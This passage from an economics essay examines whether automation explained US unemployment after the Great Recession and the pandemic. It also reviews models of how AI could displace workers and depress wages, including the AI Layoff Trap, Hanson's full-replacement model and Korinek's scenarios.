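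Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found more direct evidence that a recession can speed up automation. In a 2018 study, they compared American online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015. They estimated how hard the recession would hit each city from the city's mix of industries beforehand, so that local employers' later decisions would not affect the measure. Employers in harder-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and computer skills more than employers elsewhere. Firms that raised their requirements more also tended to invest more, and requirements rose most in routine office jobs.

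Employers may simply have become choosier because they had more applicants. Alicia Modestino and colleagues found that many employers lowered their requirements again between 2010 and 2014, as workers became harder to find. But the difference between cities in Hershbein and Kahn's data remained at the end of 2015, when national unemployment had fallen to 5%. A temporary surplus of applicants does not easily explain this lasting difference or the extra investment. Probably some employers had raised their standards only while applicants were plentiful, and others had changed how the work was done.

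## The Great Recession, the pandemic and their recoveries, 2008–2023

The recession that began in December 2007 followed a fall in American house prices and a banking crisis. Unemployment rose from 5.0% to a peak of 10.0% in October 2009 and stayed above 7% for five years. Few people thought machines had caused the crash. But output was back at its old peak by 2011, while the number of jobs did not recover until 2014. Many people suspected that firms had learned to manage without the workers they had dismissed.

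### Machines, mismatch and unwanted workers

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that digital technology was improving faster than workers could adapt to it. After the recession, firms soon resumed buying equipment and software, but not hiring. The United States also ended the 2000s with no more jobs than it had at the start.

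Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made the best-known case for mismatch in an August 2010 speech, *Inside the FOMC*. Over the previous year, the job openings rate (vacancies as a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled) had risen by about 20%, yet unemployment had also risen slightly. Based on the 2000–2008 Beveridge curve, an openings rate of 2.2% should have meant unemployment of about 6.5%, but the actual rate was 9.5%. Kocherlakota blamed the gap on workers with the wrong skills or in the wrong places, and said that the Fed could not "transform construction workers into manufacturing workers".

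He concluded that mismatch accounted for most of the existing unemployment, but his gap of three points was less than a third of all unemployment, though about two-thirds of the rise since the recession began. Remapping Debate's *Can the anti-inflation reflex be tamed?* noted that even if structural causes had added three points, they could not explain the whole increase from 5.0% in April 2008 to 9.6% in August 2010.

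Tyler Cowen suggested in 2010 that some of the unemployed were "zero marginal product" workers, whose work added nothing to output. He reasoned that if firms could dismiss millions of people and soon produce as much as before, many of those people had been adding very little. Some workers may even reduce output, for example by making costly mistakes. Employers who cannot identify these workers may avoid hiring anyone who has been unemployed for long, even at a lower wage.

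But a worker's marginal product also depends on customers. Even the best waiter adds nothing to the output of an empty restaurant.

Kling made a related argument in a November 2011 post for Econlib. Many people, he wrote, had been unemployed for so long that they would probably never return to their old industry. Shop assistants who had lost their jobs to internet shopping, for example, would not get them back even if inflation cut real wages by 10% or 20%. The economist Bill Woolsey replied in the comments that technology had been displacing people for a century, but unemployment had started rising only when spending fell. Spending was by then 14% below its earlier trend. Woolsey also saw no need to wait for entrepreneurs to invent new uses for labour, since firms could make a little more of nearly everything they already sold.

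### Measuring mismatch

Kocherlakota treated all the unemployment that vacancies could not explain as mismatch. This is risky, because firms can leave vacancies open for other reasons. An employer with fifty applicants may advertise a job at low pay and wait for an ideal candidate. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The open questions about the rise of U.S. job openings* reports that openings rose by 138% in the years after June 2009, but hires by only 39%. In the same centre's *The Great Recession and its aftermath*, the economist Jesse Rothstein thought the increase in openings reflected weaker recruiting efforts, lower starting pay or higher requirements, not a shortage of qualified people. Openings rose only modestly in the information sector, where new technology was most likely to demand new skills.

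Kocherlakota also spoke roughly a year into the recovery, when unemployment is often higher than the Beveridge curve predicts. Hiring takes time, so vacancies tend to recover before unemployment does.

Şahin, Song and colleagues measured mismatch more directly in *Mismatch Unemployment* (2010, revised until 2013). They counted job seekers and vacancies in each industry and occupation, and calculated how many more people firms would have hired if job seekers could have moved freely to wherever their chances were best.

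An invented economy with two trades shows how mismatch reduces hiring. Construction has 160 job seekers and 40 vacancies, while health care has 40 job seekers and 160 vacancies. Each trade's monthly hires equal half the square root of the product of its job seekers and vacancies, so each hires 40 people, or 80 in total. If 120 construction job seekers could switch to health care immediately, each trade would have one job seeker per vacancy. Construction would then hire 20 people and health care 80, or 100 in total. Mismatch therefore reduces monthly hires by a fifth.

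In the United States, mismatch between industries reduced hires by 2% to 3% in 2006 and by 7% to 8% in mid-2009. Şahin and colleagues worked out how much this and other kinds of mismatch had added to the unemployment rate, which rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2006 and October 2009. The categories in the table overlap, so adding the figures together would count some of the mismatch twice.

| Mismatch between | Points added to unemployment | Share of the rise |
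|---|---|---|
| 17 industries | 0.75 | 14% |
| Broad occupations | 1.15 | 21% |
| Narrower occupations | 1.6 | 29% |
| Routine and non-routine work, manual and cognitive | 0.67 | 12% |
| Counties | 0.14 | 3% |

Şahin and colleagues call these figures upper limits because, in practice, builders can't quickly become nurses. However, narrower categories show more mismatch, and even the narrowest in the table are fairly broad. Mismatch may also have led firms to create fewer vacancies, which could add as much as half a percentage point.

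The figure for routine work, the most relevant to machines, is at most about an eighth of the rise. But this method counts only people looking for work in the wrong place. It would miss people whom no employer wanted in any occupation, so it cannot rule out Cowen's hypothesis or the stronger form of the machine explanation.

Mismatch is even less convincing as a reason why unemployment stayed high. Mismatch fell throughout 2010, when unemployment was still above 9%. Lazear and Spletzer (2012) likewise found in *The United States Labor Market* that mismatch rose during the recession and then fell at the same rate. It had also risen around the 2001 recession, so it seems to be partly a result of slumps.

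Other methods led to similar conclusions. *Mismatch Shocks and Unemployment During the Great Recession* (2015) used a statistical model of the whole economy and estimated that less effective matching of workers to jobs had added about 1.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. In *The Labor Market Four Years Into the Crisis*, Rothstein (2012) reviewed the structural explanations and found little evidence for them. CEPR pointed out that in November 2011 no major sector had half as many job openings as unemployed workers.

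This was one of the few economic questions on which left-leaning and conservative researchers largely agreed. CEPR's co-founder, Baker (2012), blamed lost demand after the housing collapse, and the Heritage Foundation's *Supply and Demand* also concluded that mismatch was not the main cause of the weak job market. Still, if mismatch caused a third of the rise in unemployment, it affected a lot of people. Marginal Revolution's *Was there mismatch unemployment during the Great Recession?* (2014) recalled that people were mocked for arguing that mismatch played some role, though a limited one, and cited Şahin and colleagues in their defence.

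### Looking for the missing customers

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi tested the spending explanation in a 2014 study of American counties. House prices fell much further in some counties than in others, so households lost very different amounts of wealth. If they responded by spending less, restaurants and shops should have cut the most jobs where housing wealth fell furthest. Factories should have cut jobs everywhere, because their customers live all over the country. Mian and Sufi found both patterns. Neither differences in the size of the local construction industry nor tighter lending by local banks explained them.

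Machines are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to replace waiters mainly in places where houses had lost value. An earlier version of the study estimated that lost housing wealth accounted for about two-thirds of the jobs lost between 2007 and 2009. That estimate is less certain than the link between falling house values and local job losses, because comparing counties cannot measure changes that affected all of them equally.

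In *What causes persistently high unemployment?*, Michaillat and Saez used national figures to distinguish weak demand from other causes. They imagine an economy in which every firm is a restaurant. If the unemployed searched less hard, perhaps because they could claim benefits for longer, employment would fall and restaurants would find it harder to recruit. In 2008 and 2009, employment fell but recruiting became easier, which suggests that firms wanted fewer workers.

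Firms could have wanted fewer workers because of new technology. Suppose restaurants buy microwave ovens that halve the time customers wait for a meal. They serve more meals, but more of their tables are empty at any one time. New technology should therefore raise output while making firms less busy. If customers stay away instead, output should fall as firms become less busy, as happened in 2009.

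This is good evidence about the main cause of the slump, but it does not measure how much other causes contributed. A related model in *An Economical Business-Cycle Model* (2019) also predicts that a fall in productivity or in the number of people seeking work would raise the number of vacancies per unemployed person, but that number was far lower after 2008.

### Kocherlakota changes his mind

By September 2012, Kocherlakota had dropped most of his argument. He now wanted the Fed to keep interest rates extraordinarily low until unemployment fell to 5.5%, as long as inflation stayed close to 2%. Kocherlakota (2016) gave two reasons in *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*. He had expected a fast fall in unemployment to cause too much inflation, but inflation had weakened in 2011 and fallen below 2% in early 2012. Research that Lazear summarised at a conference that summer had also convinced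 him that his worries about mismatch were largely misplaced.

He thought the Fed's policymakers as a group had made a worse mistake. In late 2009 and again in late 2010, the typical member expected that, with the right policy, unemployment would still be about 7% and inflation only 1.5% three years later. They were therefore aiming for a slow recovery even though they did not expect a faster one to push inflation above their goal.

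Sumner had argued from the start that mismatch, even if it existed, would not justify tight money. In *It's not structural, and it wouldn't matter if it was*, on The Money Illusion, he replied to Kocherlakota that workers have more reason to retrain or move when spending is growing. For example, a builder is more likely to train as a machinist if factories are hiring.

### The Anti-FAQ and its critics

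Yudkowsky published *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* in 2013, when unemployment was still above 7%. He argued that automation could not explain the high unemployment, because people had been losing jobs to machines for centuries and finding new ones. Automation had not suddenly sped up in 2008 either, so it could not explain why people were unable to get back jobs like the ones they had lost. He concluded that something had gone wrong with "the engine of reemployment". While it was broken, new machines might add to unemployment, but so might imports or a new class of graduates.

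He thought people still had work for others to do. Many would hire a cook or a cleaner if they could afford one. Maids had become rare because they found better jobs, not because nobody wanted their help.

Yudkowsky suspected tight monetary policy, but he also listed many other possible causes, without claiming that all of them mattered. It had become harder to enter trades such as hairdressing without a licence. Low earners could lose 70 cents or more of each extra dollar to taxes and reduced benefits. Firms trained fewer people on the job, college had become more expensive, and employers worried more about lawsuits.

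He also compared the United States with Germany and Australia. German unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after labour-market reforms, although Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States. Australia's central bank kept nominal GDP growing steadily, and the country avoided a serious slump.

Neither comparison shows that his preferred explanations were right. One reader said that German statistics now counted people in temporary jobs paying one euro an hour as employed. Another thought that Australia owed its success to selling minerals to China. Australia also had a higher minimum wage and stricter rules on firing, which should have discouraged hiring if regulation was the main problem. But both countries had access to the same machines as the United States, so the comparisons are still evidence against machines as the only cause.

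Yudkowsky called the writer Gwern's objections the most impressive case for the other side that he had seen. Gwern argued that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. Computers improved for decades before they noticeably raised productivity. Employers may also put off replacing workers with machines until a recession, as Jaimovich and Siu's findings on routine jobs suggest. The causes Yudkowsky suspected had not changed suddenly in 2008 either. New York's limit on taxi licences, for instance, dated from 1937.

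Gwern also thought that computers were starting to replace intelligence, as earlier machines had replaced muscle, leaving some people with nothing an employer would pay for. Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (2013) also stressed that robots would do cognitive work, but this was a prediction, so it could not explain the unemployment of 2013.

Another reader questioned whether re-employment had broken down at all. Yudkowsky had noted that US nominal GDP was back at its previous level but jobs were not. The reader replied that nominal GDP was still far below its previous trend, and that unemployment was about as high as one would expect with output growing so slowly.

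This is probably the most important objection. Suppose that in the economy with 100 workers, spending falls below 10,000 and takes five years to return to that level, while wages rise by 2% a year from 100. The wage is then about 110, so 10,000 pays for only 91 workers. Nine people are unemployed even though spending has returned to its old level, and no new obstacle to hiring is needed to explain why.

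Some readers tried to test the machine explanation. One argued that automation was now destroying jobs faster than people could find new ones, and predicted that the share of workers leaving or losing their jobs each month would be higher than in the past. According to official figures, that share had fallen from 4.0% in December 2000 to 3.2%. The reader conceded the point but wondered whether the figures left out many temporary workers.

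### The recovery to 2019

Unemployment kept falling and reached 3.5% in September 2019, the lowest rate in fifty years. Inflation was still below 2%, so even the 5.5% unemployment threshold that Kocherlakota proposed in 2012 was too cautious.

Hardly any of the reforms on Yudkowsky's list had happened. The Fed had not adopted a nominal GDP target, low earners still lost much of any extra income because their benefits shrank as they earned more, and college was no cheaper. Ride-hailing was a partial exception. Yudkowsky had suggested in the comments that it might help if people could easily sign up online to offer cheap rides, and services such as Uber grew quickly. But a 2017 government survey found that only about 1% of workers got work through any website or app.

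Yudkowsky was therefore right that machines had not made millions of people unemployable, but wrong to infer that something new was stopping employers from rehiring them. The recovery did not depend on the reforms, though they might have made it faster.

The recovery from the Great Recession was not unusually slow, given how high unemployment had risen. Robert Hall and Marianna Kudlyak studied American recoveries since the late 1940s and found that unemployment typically fell by about a tenth of its level each year. At that rate, unemployment takes about ten years to fall from 10% to 3.5%, as it did after 2009. This weakens the case for blaming new technology. Hall and Kudlyak think recoveries are gradual mainly because workers and employers take time to form lasting matches. If so, more spending might not have sped up the recovery much either.

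The recovery is also evidence against Cowen's hypothesis, at least if it means that employers would never want some workers again. Unemployment among adults who had not finished high school fell from about 15% in 2010 to about 5% in 2019. The number of people who had been looking for work for more than six months fell from 6.8 million to about 1.3 million. Some had given up looking, but the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from 75% to 80%, so many others must have found work.

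Gwern had allowed for this, arguing that a person who is not worth hiring in a slump may be worth hiring in a boom, when even a dishonest worker can earn a wage by standing on the pavement in a costume to advertise houses. This version of his argument fits the evidence better, but it makes a worker's value depend on how much customers are spending, which is close to the lack-of-demand explanation he was arguing against.

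### The pandemic and the stimulus

In early 2020, governments closed many workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19, and people stayed away from many others. American output fell by about 9% in six months, and unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. The pandemic caused this, rather than machines or an ordinary shortage of spending. Restaurants that could not safely open would not hire waiters even if their customers had plenty of money.

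Output per hour rose by more than 4% in 2020. Much of the rise came from layoffs rather than automation, because hotels, restaurants and shops had let go of so many low-paid workers that the average remaining job was more productive.

The government spent roughly $5 trillion on relief in 2020 and 2021, including cheques to most households, higher unemployment benefits and loans to firms that kept their staff. The Fed cut interest rates to near zero and bought huge amounts of bonds. As a result, total spending recovered much faster than it had after 2008.

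| | After the Great Recession | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest unemployment | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| Time from then until unemployment was below 4% | About eight and a half years | 20 months |
| Lowest unemployment in the recovery | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Nominal GDP | Did not regain its old trend | Regained its old trend by the end of 2021 |
| Highest yearly inflation in consumer prices | 3.9% | 9.1% |

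The contrast favours the spending explanation, but the two slumps differed. Of the 23 million people unemployed in April 2020, 18 million expected their employers to call them back. They did not need to find a new employer or learn a new trade, so unemployment would have fallen quickly when workplaces reopened, even with less stimulus.

The number of people who had lost their jobs for good is a fairer comparison. It peaked at just under 4 million in late 2020 and was back to normal by mid-2022. Some economists had expected the recovery to take much longer. Early in the pandemic, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that up to 42% of layoffs would be permanent, as business moved away from crowded shops and offices. Many people did change employers or industries, but because demand was strong, there were plenty of jobs to move to.

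The Beveridge curve shifted outward again, and economists resumed arguing about mismatch. In March 2022 there were about 12 million vacancies, or two for every unemployed person. Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers warned that vacancies probably could not fall far without a large rise in unemployment. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller, at the Fed, thought they could. By the end of 2023 vacancies had fallen to about 9 million while unemployment was only 3.7%, so for the second time in fifteen years much of an apparent structural change had faded without a retraining of the workforce.

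### The price of a fast recovery

Unemployment fell to 3.4% in January 2023, but inflation had peaked at 9.1% the previous June, its highest rate in forty years. Prices rose partly because the pandemic had disrupted supplies of many goods and energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation was also high in Europe, where governments had generally spent less on stimulus. But total American spending, measured by nominal GDP, grew by about 12% during 2021, much faster than firms could raise output, so part of the increase was bound to raise prices.

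The inflation shows that spending can exceed what the economy can produce, but not that millions of the unemployed were unemployable. Inflation fell to 3.4% by December 2023 with hardly any increase in unemployment, though the Fed had raised interest rates above 5% to reduce inflation. If unemployment below 4% had been far too low for the economy to sustain, inflation should have stayed high until unemployment rose.

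### People outside the unemployment rate

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so the share of people with a job is a useful check on it. By mid-2023, 81% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, more than before either slump but slightly fewer than in 2000. One of Yudkowsky's readers had argued that machines had been reducing employment since about 2000, and that the housing boom had hidden this for a few years. The later figures are consistent with a small effect from machines.

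The long decline in men's participation is harder to dismiss. Strong demand stopped it after 2014, but the share of men in this age group who were working or looking for work was still only about 89% in 2023. The drop since 1960 amounts to about 5 million men, almost as many as all the officially unemployed. Poor health, criminal records and longer education probably account for some of them, and machines may account for others. Women's participation, by contrast, reached a record high in 2023, so employers were still finding work for more people.

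Machines can also lower workers' pay without putting them out of work. Strong demand seems to offset some of this. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that competition for workers after the pandemic raised the lowest wages fastest, reversing about a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. Many other workers lost ground because prices rose faster than average pay in 2021 and 2022. Most of the gap remained even when almost everyone who wanted a job had one, so a shortage of spending cannot be the only reason for it.

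## How automation itself could cause mass unemployment

Machines do not seem to have been the main cause of any large rise in American unemployment since 1929, but they might cause mass unemployment in two ways. First, firms could replace workers with machines, and those workers would then spend less, so sales would fall and more people would lose their jobs. Second, machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people can, so employers would have no reason to pay a living wage even when customers are spending freely. Extra spending would end the unemployment in the first case but not in the second.

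### The AI Layoff Trap

Malthus and Sismondi feared that there would be too few buyers for what an economy could make, and in 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee predicted that automation would cause such a shortage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep automating even if they foresaw this. A firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker, but bears only part of the fall in sales when that worker spends less, because the worker also bought things from other firms.

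Suppose that ten firms share a market equally and each has one job that AI could do. A firm that automates saves 3. The worker it dismisses spends 10 less on the ten firms' products, so each firm loses 1 in sales. The table shows how one firm's profit changes.

| | This firm keeps its worker | This firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other nine automate | 0 | +2 |
| All of the other nine automate | −9 | −7 |

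Each firm gains 2 by automating, whatever the others do, so all ten automate and each ends up 7 worse off than if none had. An agreement to hold back would not last, because every firm would gain by breaking it. A single firm that owned the whole market would keep its workers, because it would bear the full loss of 10 in sales if it automated. Competition therefore makes the problem worse.

In the model, the spending lost when AI takes a job is:

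*wage × share of income spent in this market × share of lost income that the worker does not replace*

A firm automates if it saves more than its own share of the lost sales. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the market, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost income. For every 100 in wages cut, the firm saves 70 and the market loses 35 in sales, so some automation benefits the firms as a group. But each further task is harder to automate than the last, and with many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profit.

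If handing tasks over to AI costs nothing beyond the price of the AI, all the firms lose, as in the table, only if workers' lost spending is greater than what the firms save. This is less likely if AI is very cheap. If AI were free, a firm would save the worker's whole wage, which is at least as much as the worker could have spent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates it. In the illustration, the tax would be 9. Automating would then save a firm 3 and cost it 10, so it would keep its worker. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and as more displaced workers found good jobs, it could lower the tax. If only one country introduced the tax, it might drive automation abroad.

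They are less hopeful about a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone whether or not they work. It would raise each firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automated, so automating would still bring an extra 2. They conclude that a basic income would cushion the losses without slowing automation. But a large enough basic income could still maintain spending, even if it didn't slow automation. Payments only to displaced workers would do more in the model, because they replace the particular spending that automation removes.

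### Where the money goes

The trap works only if money leaves the market. The figures in the table fit the model if a worker earned 10, spent all of it on the ten firms' products and cannot find another income, while AI does the job for 7. After the worker leaves, the whole 10 still goes to somebody, because the firm pays 7 to the AI's supplier and its owner keeps the other 3.

John Lewis, a researcher at the Bank of England, made this point on the Bank's staff blog, answering readers who asked who would buy the extra output if robots made workers poor. He wrote that someone must own the robots, and that the owners will spend, invest or save their income. If they save it, banks can lend it to others.

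The basic version of the Layoff Trap model assumes that owners spend nothing in the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also try a version in which owners spend part of their profits there. This makes the trap smaller, but in the illustration owners would have to spend more than three times what they saved to make up for the lost sales, which is impossible. However, this calculation counts only the 3 that the owner saves, and leaves out anything the AI supplier's staff and shareholders might buy with the other 7.

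In the model, firms make as much as before and the price falls until buyers take all of it, so nobody loses a job because sales are weak. The only people out of work are those AI replaced, and the share of their income that they recover is an assumption. The model therefore explains why firms might automate more than is good for them, but not how one round of layoffs leads to the next. Explaining that would require a model in which prices or wages are slow to fall, as they usually are in practice.

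Falling wages could slow automation by making people cheaper relative to AI. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that wages might have to fall close to the cost of the AI to stop automation entirely, and people who kept their jobs would then have little to spend.

They describe the trap as a weakness in how markets work and do not claim that it has already caused a crisis. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many workers, since a cheaper way of working should normally raise profits.

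### Restoring the lost spending

The model has no central bank, and its government does not try to keep total spending up. In the economy with 100 workers and total spending of 10,000, a machine that doubled output per worker did not eliminate any jobs, because all the spending still went to workers. Suppose instead that half the spending goes to the machine's owner. The remaining 5,000 pays only 50 workers at the same wage, and with the machine they can make as much as 100 did without it.

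If total spending doubled to 20,000, firms could hire the other 50 people and sell twice as many goods without raising prices. The owner would then receive 10,000. If the owner spends this money, or lends it to someone who does, everyone can keep their job. If the owner hoards it, the central bank or the government has to get other people to spend more.

Lewis thought that monetary policy could usually achieve this. One of his readers disagreed, noting that interest rates had been falling for decades and asking what would happen if the rate needed to balance saving and investment were far below zero. This is the liquidity trap again, and automation could make it more likely by moving income from workers to owners, who tend to save more of it. Lewis expected a transformative technology to create plenty of opportunities to invest those savings. That seems likely while firms are building data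 centres and power stations, but they will not keep building if they expect few customers.

A government could instead tax the owners, or borrow from them, and give the money to people who would spend it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) examines when this stops working. In rich countries, taxes take about a third of the cost of employing a worker, but much less of the profit when AI does the same job. In the simulation, if a government promises everyone a basic income without broadening its taxes, its debt grows out of control. Countries that import their AI also lose much of the profit to foreign owners as licence fees. Ordinary taxes on companies or robots largely miss these fees, but a tax on AI revenue earned in the country would reach them.

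Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so the simulation cannot show whether spending would fall short. It does show that a government might be unable to pay for the remedy when the remedy is most needed. Policy could also come too late, since central banks tend to be slow to notice that productivity has sped up.

If policy failed in one of these ways, automation and lack of demand would both cause the unemployment, as in the hot-dog economy when buyers wanted only 12 pairs.

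### AI applicants in a simulated job market

When a machine makes a product cheaper, the effect on jobs depends on how much more of it people buy. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) tests this in a computer simulation with 300 people and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. AI systems apply for jobs alongside people and do the work for 70% of the human wage. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant and add positions when they expect the extra output to pay for itself.

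| Extra sales from a 1% price cut | Rise in unemployment | Fewer people employed |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.5% | 7.2 points | 21.6 |
| about 2% | 4.1 points | 12.2 |
| about 4% | 0.7 points | 2.2 |
| about 8% | 0.3 points | 0.8 |

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs in every case. When customers respond strongly to lower prices, firms grow enough to employ nearly as many people as before. Unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points when Fofanah stopped firms from adding any positions.

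More surprisingly, cheaper AI displaces fewer people. Unemployment rises by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person, compared with 4.1 points when AI is cheaper. At equal cost, firms have little reason to expand, but AI systems still fill many openings because they apply constantly and their supply never runs out. No firm dismisses anyone to make room for AI in this case, so laws against dismissal would not help.

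Fofanah presents the figures as an illustration of a mechanism, not a forecast. Wages cannot fall in the simulation, and even without AI, the main case has only about 250 positions for 300 people. Simulated customers also do not buy less when people lose their jobs, which leaves out the lost spending that drives the Layoff Trap.

The results in the lower rows of the table are also too optimistic for a whole economy unless total spending grows. A single firm that cuts its price by 1% may sell 8% more, partly by taking customers from other firms. If every firm cuts its price by 1% and total spending stays the same, people can buy only about 1% more, which is a weaker response than any Fofanah tried. For the whole economy to get those results, people would have to spend much more in total, which again depends on what owners, central banks and governments do.

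### Hanson's model of full replacement

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. He circulated a first version in 1998. In his model, people and computers can both do every job, but people are much better at some and only slightly better at others. Each job also makes the others more valuable. For example, good stock-tracking software makes a shop manager more productive.

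At first computers are expensive, so they do only the few jobs that suit them best. People do everything else, and their wages rise because the computers make their work more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and people move into the jobs where their advantage over computers is greatest.

Eventually the price of a computer limits what people can earn. Suppose a person does the remaining jobs three times as well as a computer that costs $20,000 a year. No employer will pay that person more than $60,000 a year, because three computers would do the same work. If the cost of computers halves every two years, as Hanson assumes, the limit falls to $30,000 after two years and $7,500 after six. He concludes that wages could fall below what people need to live on.

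Meanwhile, the economy would boom. Under assumptions Hanson considers cautious, output growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 45%, because firms can make new machine workers as fast as they need them. People who own a share of the machines could become rich, but not those who live on their wages.

Wages need not fall if people's advantage in the remaining jobs keeps growing without limit, or if customers insist that humans provide some services. Customers might want a human waiter, for example, as a sign of status. Hanson finds that if such services accounted for even 5% of output, wages would rise with the economy. He does not consider whether the boom would create new kinds of jobs.

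Hanson's model has very low wages but no unemployment, because everyone can find work at some wage. In practice, people would stop looking for work if it did not pay enough to cover food and travel, and a minimum wage would prevent employers from offering such low pay. Depending on the country's laws and benefits, full replacement could lead to unemployment, people leaving the labour force, or poverty among people with jobs.

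### The comparison with horses

Economists often compare this possibility with what happened to horses. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses became less important on farms until tractors had replaced them all.

Earlier machines had not put horses out of work. Railways took over long-distance transport, but passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then engines became small and cheap enough to do nearly everything horses did. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*,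 writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage "did not pay for their feed".

Even if machines become better than people at everything, people will still be relatively better at something, so there will be some wage at which employers would hire them. A common argument concludes from this that people will always have work, but that wage could be too low to live on.

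Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote for governments that tax machine owners. They also buy goods, which machines might make cheaper. A World Economic Forum commentary (2015) expressed the hope that machines would reduce the price of goods faster than they reduce the value of an ordinary worker's labour. According to the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, this weakens the comparison, because AI could lower the cost of living much more broadly than tractors did.

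Suppose a worker's wage falls from 100 to 20. If the cost of living falls from 40 to 10, the worker can still afford to live. If it falls only to 30, perhaps because housing and food need land and energy that machine owners also want, the worker cannot. We can't tell from Hanson's model alone which case is more likely.

### Korinek's work on wages and unemployment

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied how an economy might get to that point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity, with machines able to do more complex ones over time. In the model, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the building of new equipment. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task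 people can do and machines reach it, wages collapse.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the United States over the next few years, without estimating how likely they are. The AI company Anthropic published the study through its research institute in September 2026. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs) by 2030. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI, in which unemployment is 3.8% and workers receive 60% of national income.

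| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay for cognitive work compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay for other work compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

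Unemployment in the extreme scenario is mostly structural. Office workers' pay falls too slowly for employers to keep them, and they cannot easily become builders, electricians or nurses, who are in short supply and earn a third more. Total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, so owners of capital receive the whole gain in output. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

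The model leaves out how job losses can reduce spending and so cause more job losses, so unemployment could be higher than the table shows. It also assumes that robots do not improve quickly, which is largely why the scenarios end in 2030. If machines could also do the work of builders and nurses, displaced office workers would have no other jobs to move into, and the outcome would be closer to Hanson's.

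Results like these depend heavily on assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models AI that learns from workers and may then displace them. With figures chosen to match the US economy, productivity triples and employment falls by 23%, half of it in the first five years. But the same model also has a possible outcome in which AI keeps improving without limit and employment rises.

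### Why more spending would not be enough

Suppose a person needs $30 a day to live on, and a machine can do any work that person can do for $10 a day. No employer will pay the person more than $10. If the central bank doubles total spending and all prices double, the machine costs $20 a day and the person needs $60, so the person is no better off. If prices do not rise, firms have more orders, but they can fill them by using more machines at $10 a day.

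A person whom machines have fully replaced can't earn a living even when demand is strong. By contrast, when the problem is a lack of demand, a waiter with no customers becomes worth employing again once customers return.

More spending might help for a while if firms could not get machines quickly enough. Until the supply of machines caught up, firms would have to pay people more than 10 to meet their orders. This is one side of the race that Korinek and Suh describe.

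A government could also give the person 20 a day, pay an employer to make up the difference, or create a public job. These measures could prevent poverty, and the last two could reduce unemployment. But the government would have to continue them as long as machines were cheaper than workers. In an ordinary slump, it can stop its support once private spending recovers.

### What past recoveries can tell us

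The recoveries since the 1930s are good evidence that machines had not made people unemployable, but much weaker evidence about machines that do not exist yet. Demand for horses grew during the 19th century, before engines replaced them in the 20th. In Hanson's model, wages rise for a long time before they fall, so the early years would look much like the history we have had.

Korinek argues in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, that the importance of labour is fairly recent. For most of history, land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, and AI could end that scarcity if it lets firms manufacture labour. People have found new work after past inventions partly because machines could not think, but such AI could.

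The change may not be near. Leontief wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because computers were taking over mental work (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). More than forty years later, US unemployment is 4.0%. Lewis accepted that machines might one day replace people as they had replaced horses, but he doubted it would happen soon. He noted that computing power had grown about a trillionfold since the mid-1950s, while American output per unit of labour and capital combined had not even doubled.

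*The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* likewise accepts that the future Hanson analyzes is possible. But Yudkowsky guessed that gradual replacement would never cause mass unemployment, because AI would start improving itself and far surpass people before it took most of their jobs.

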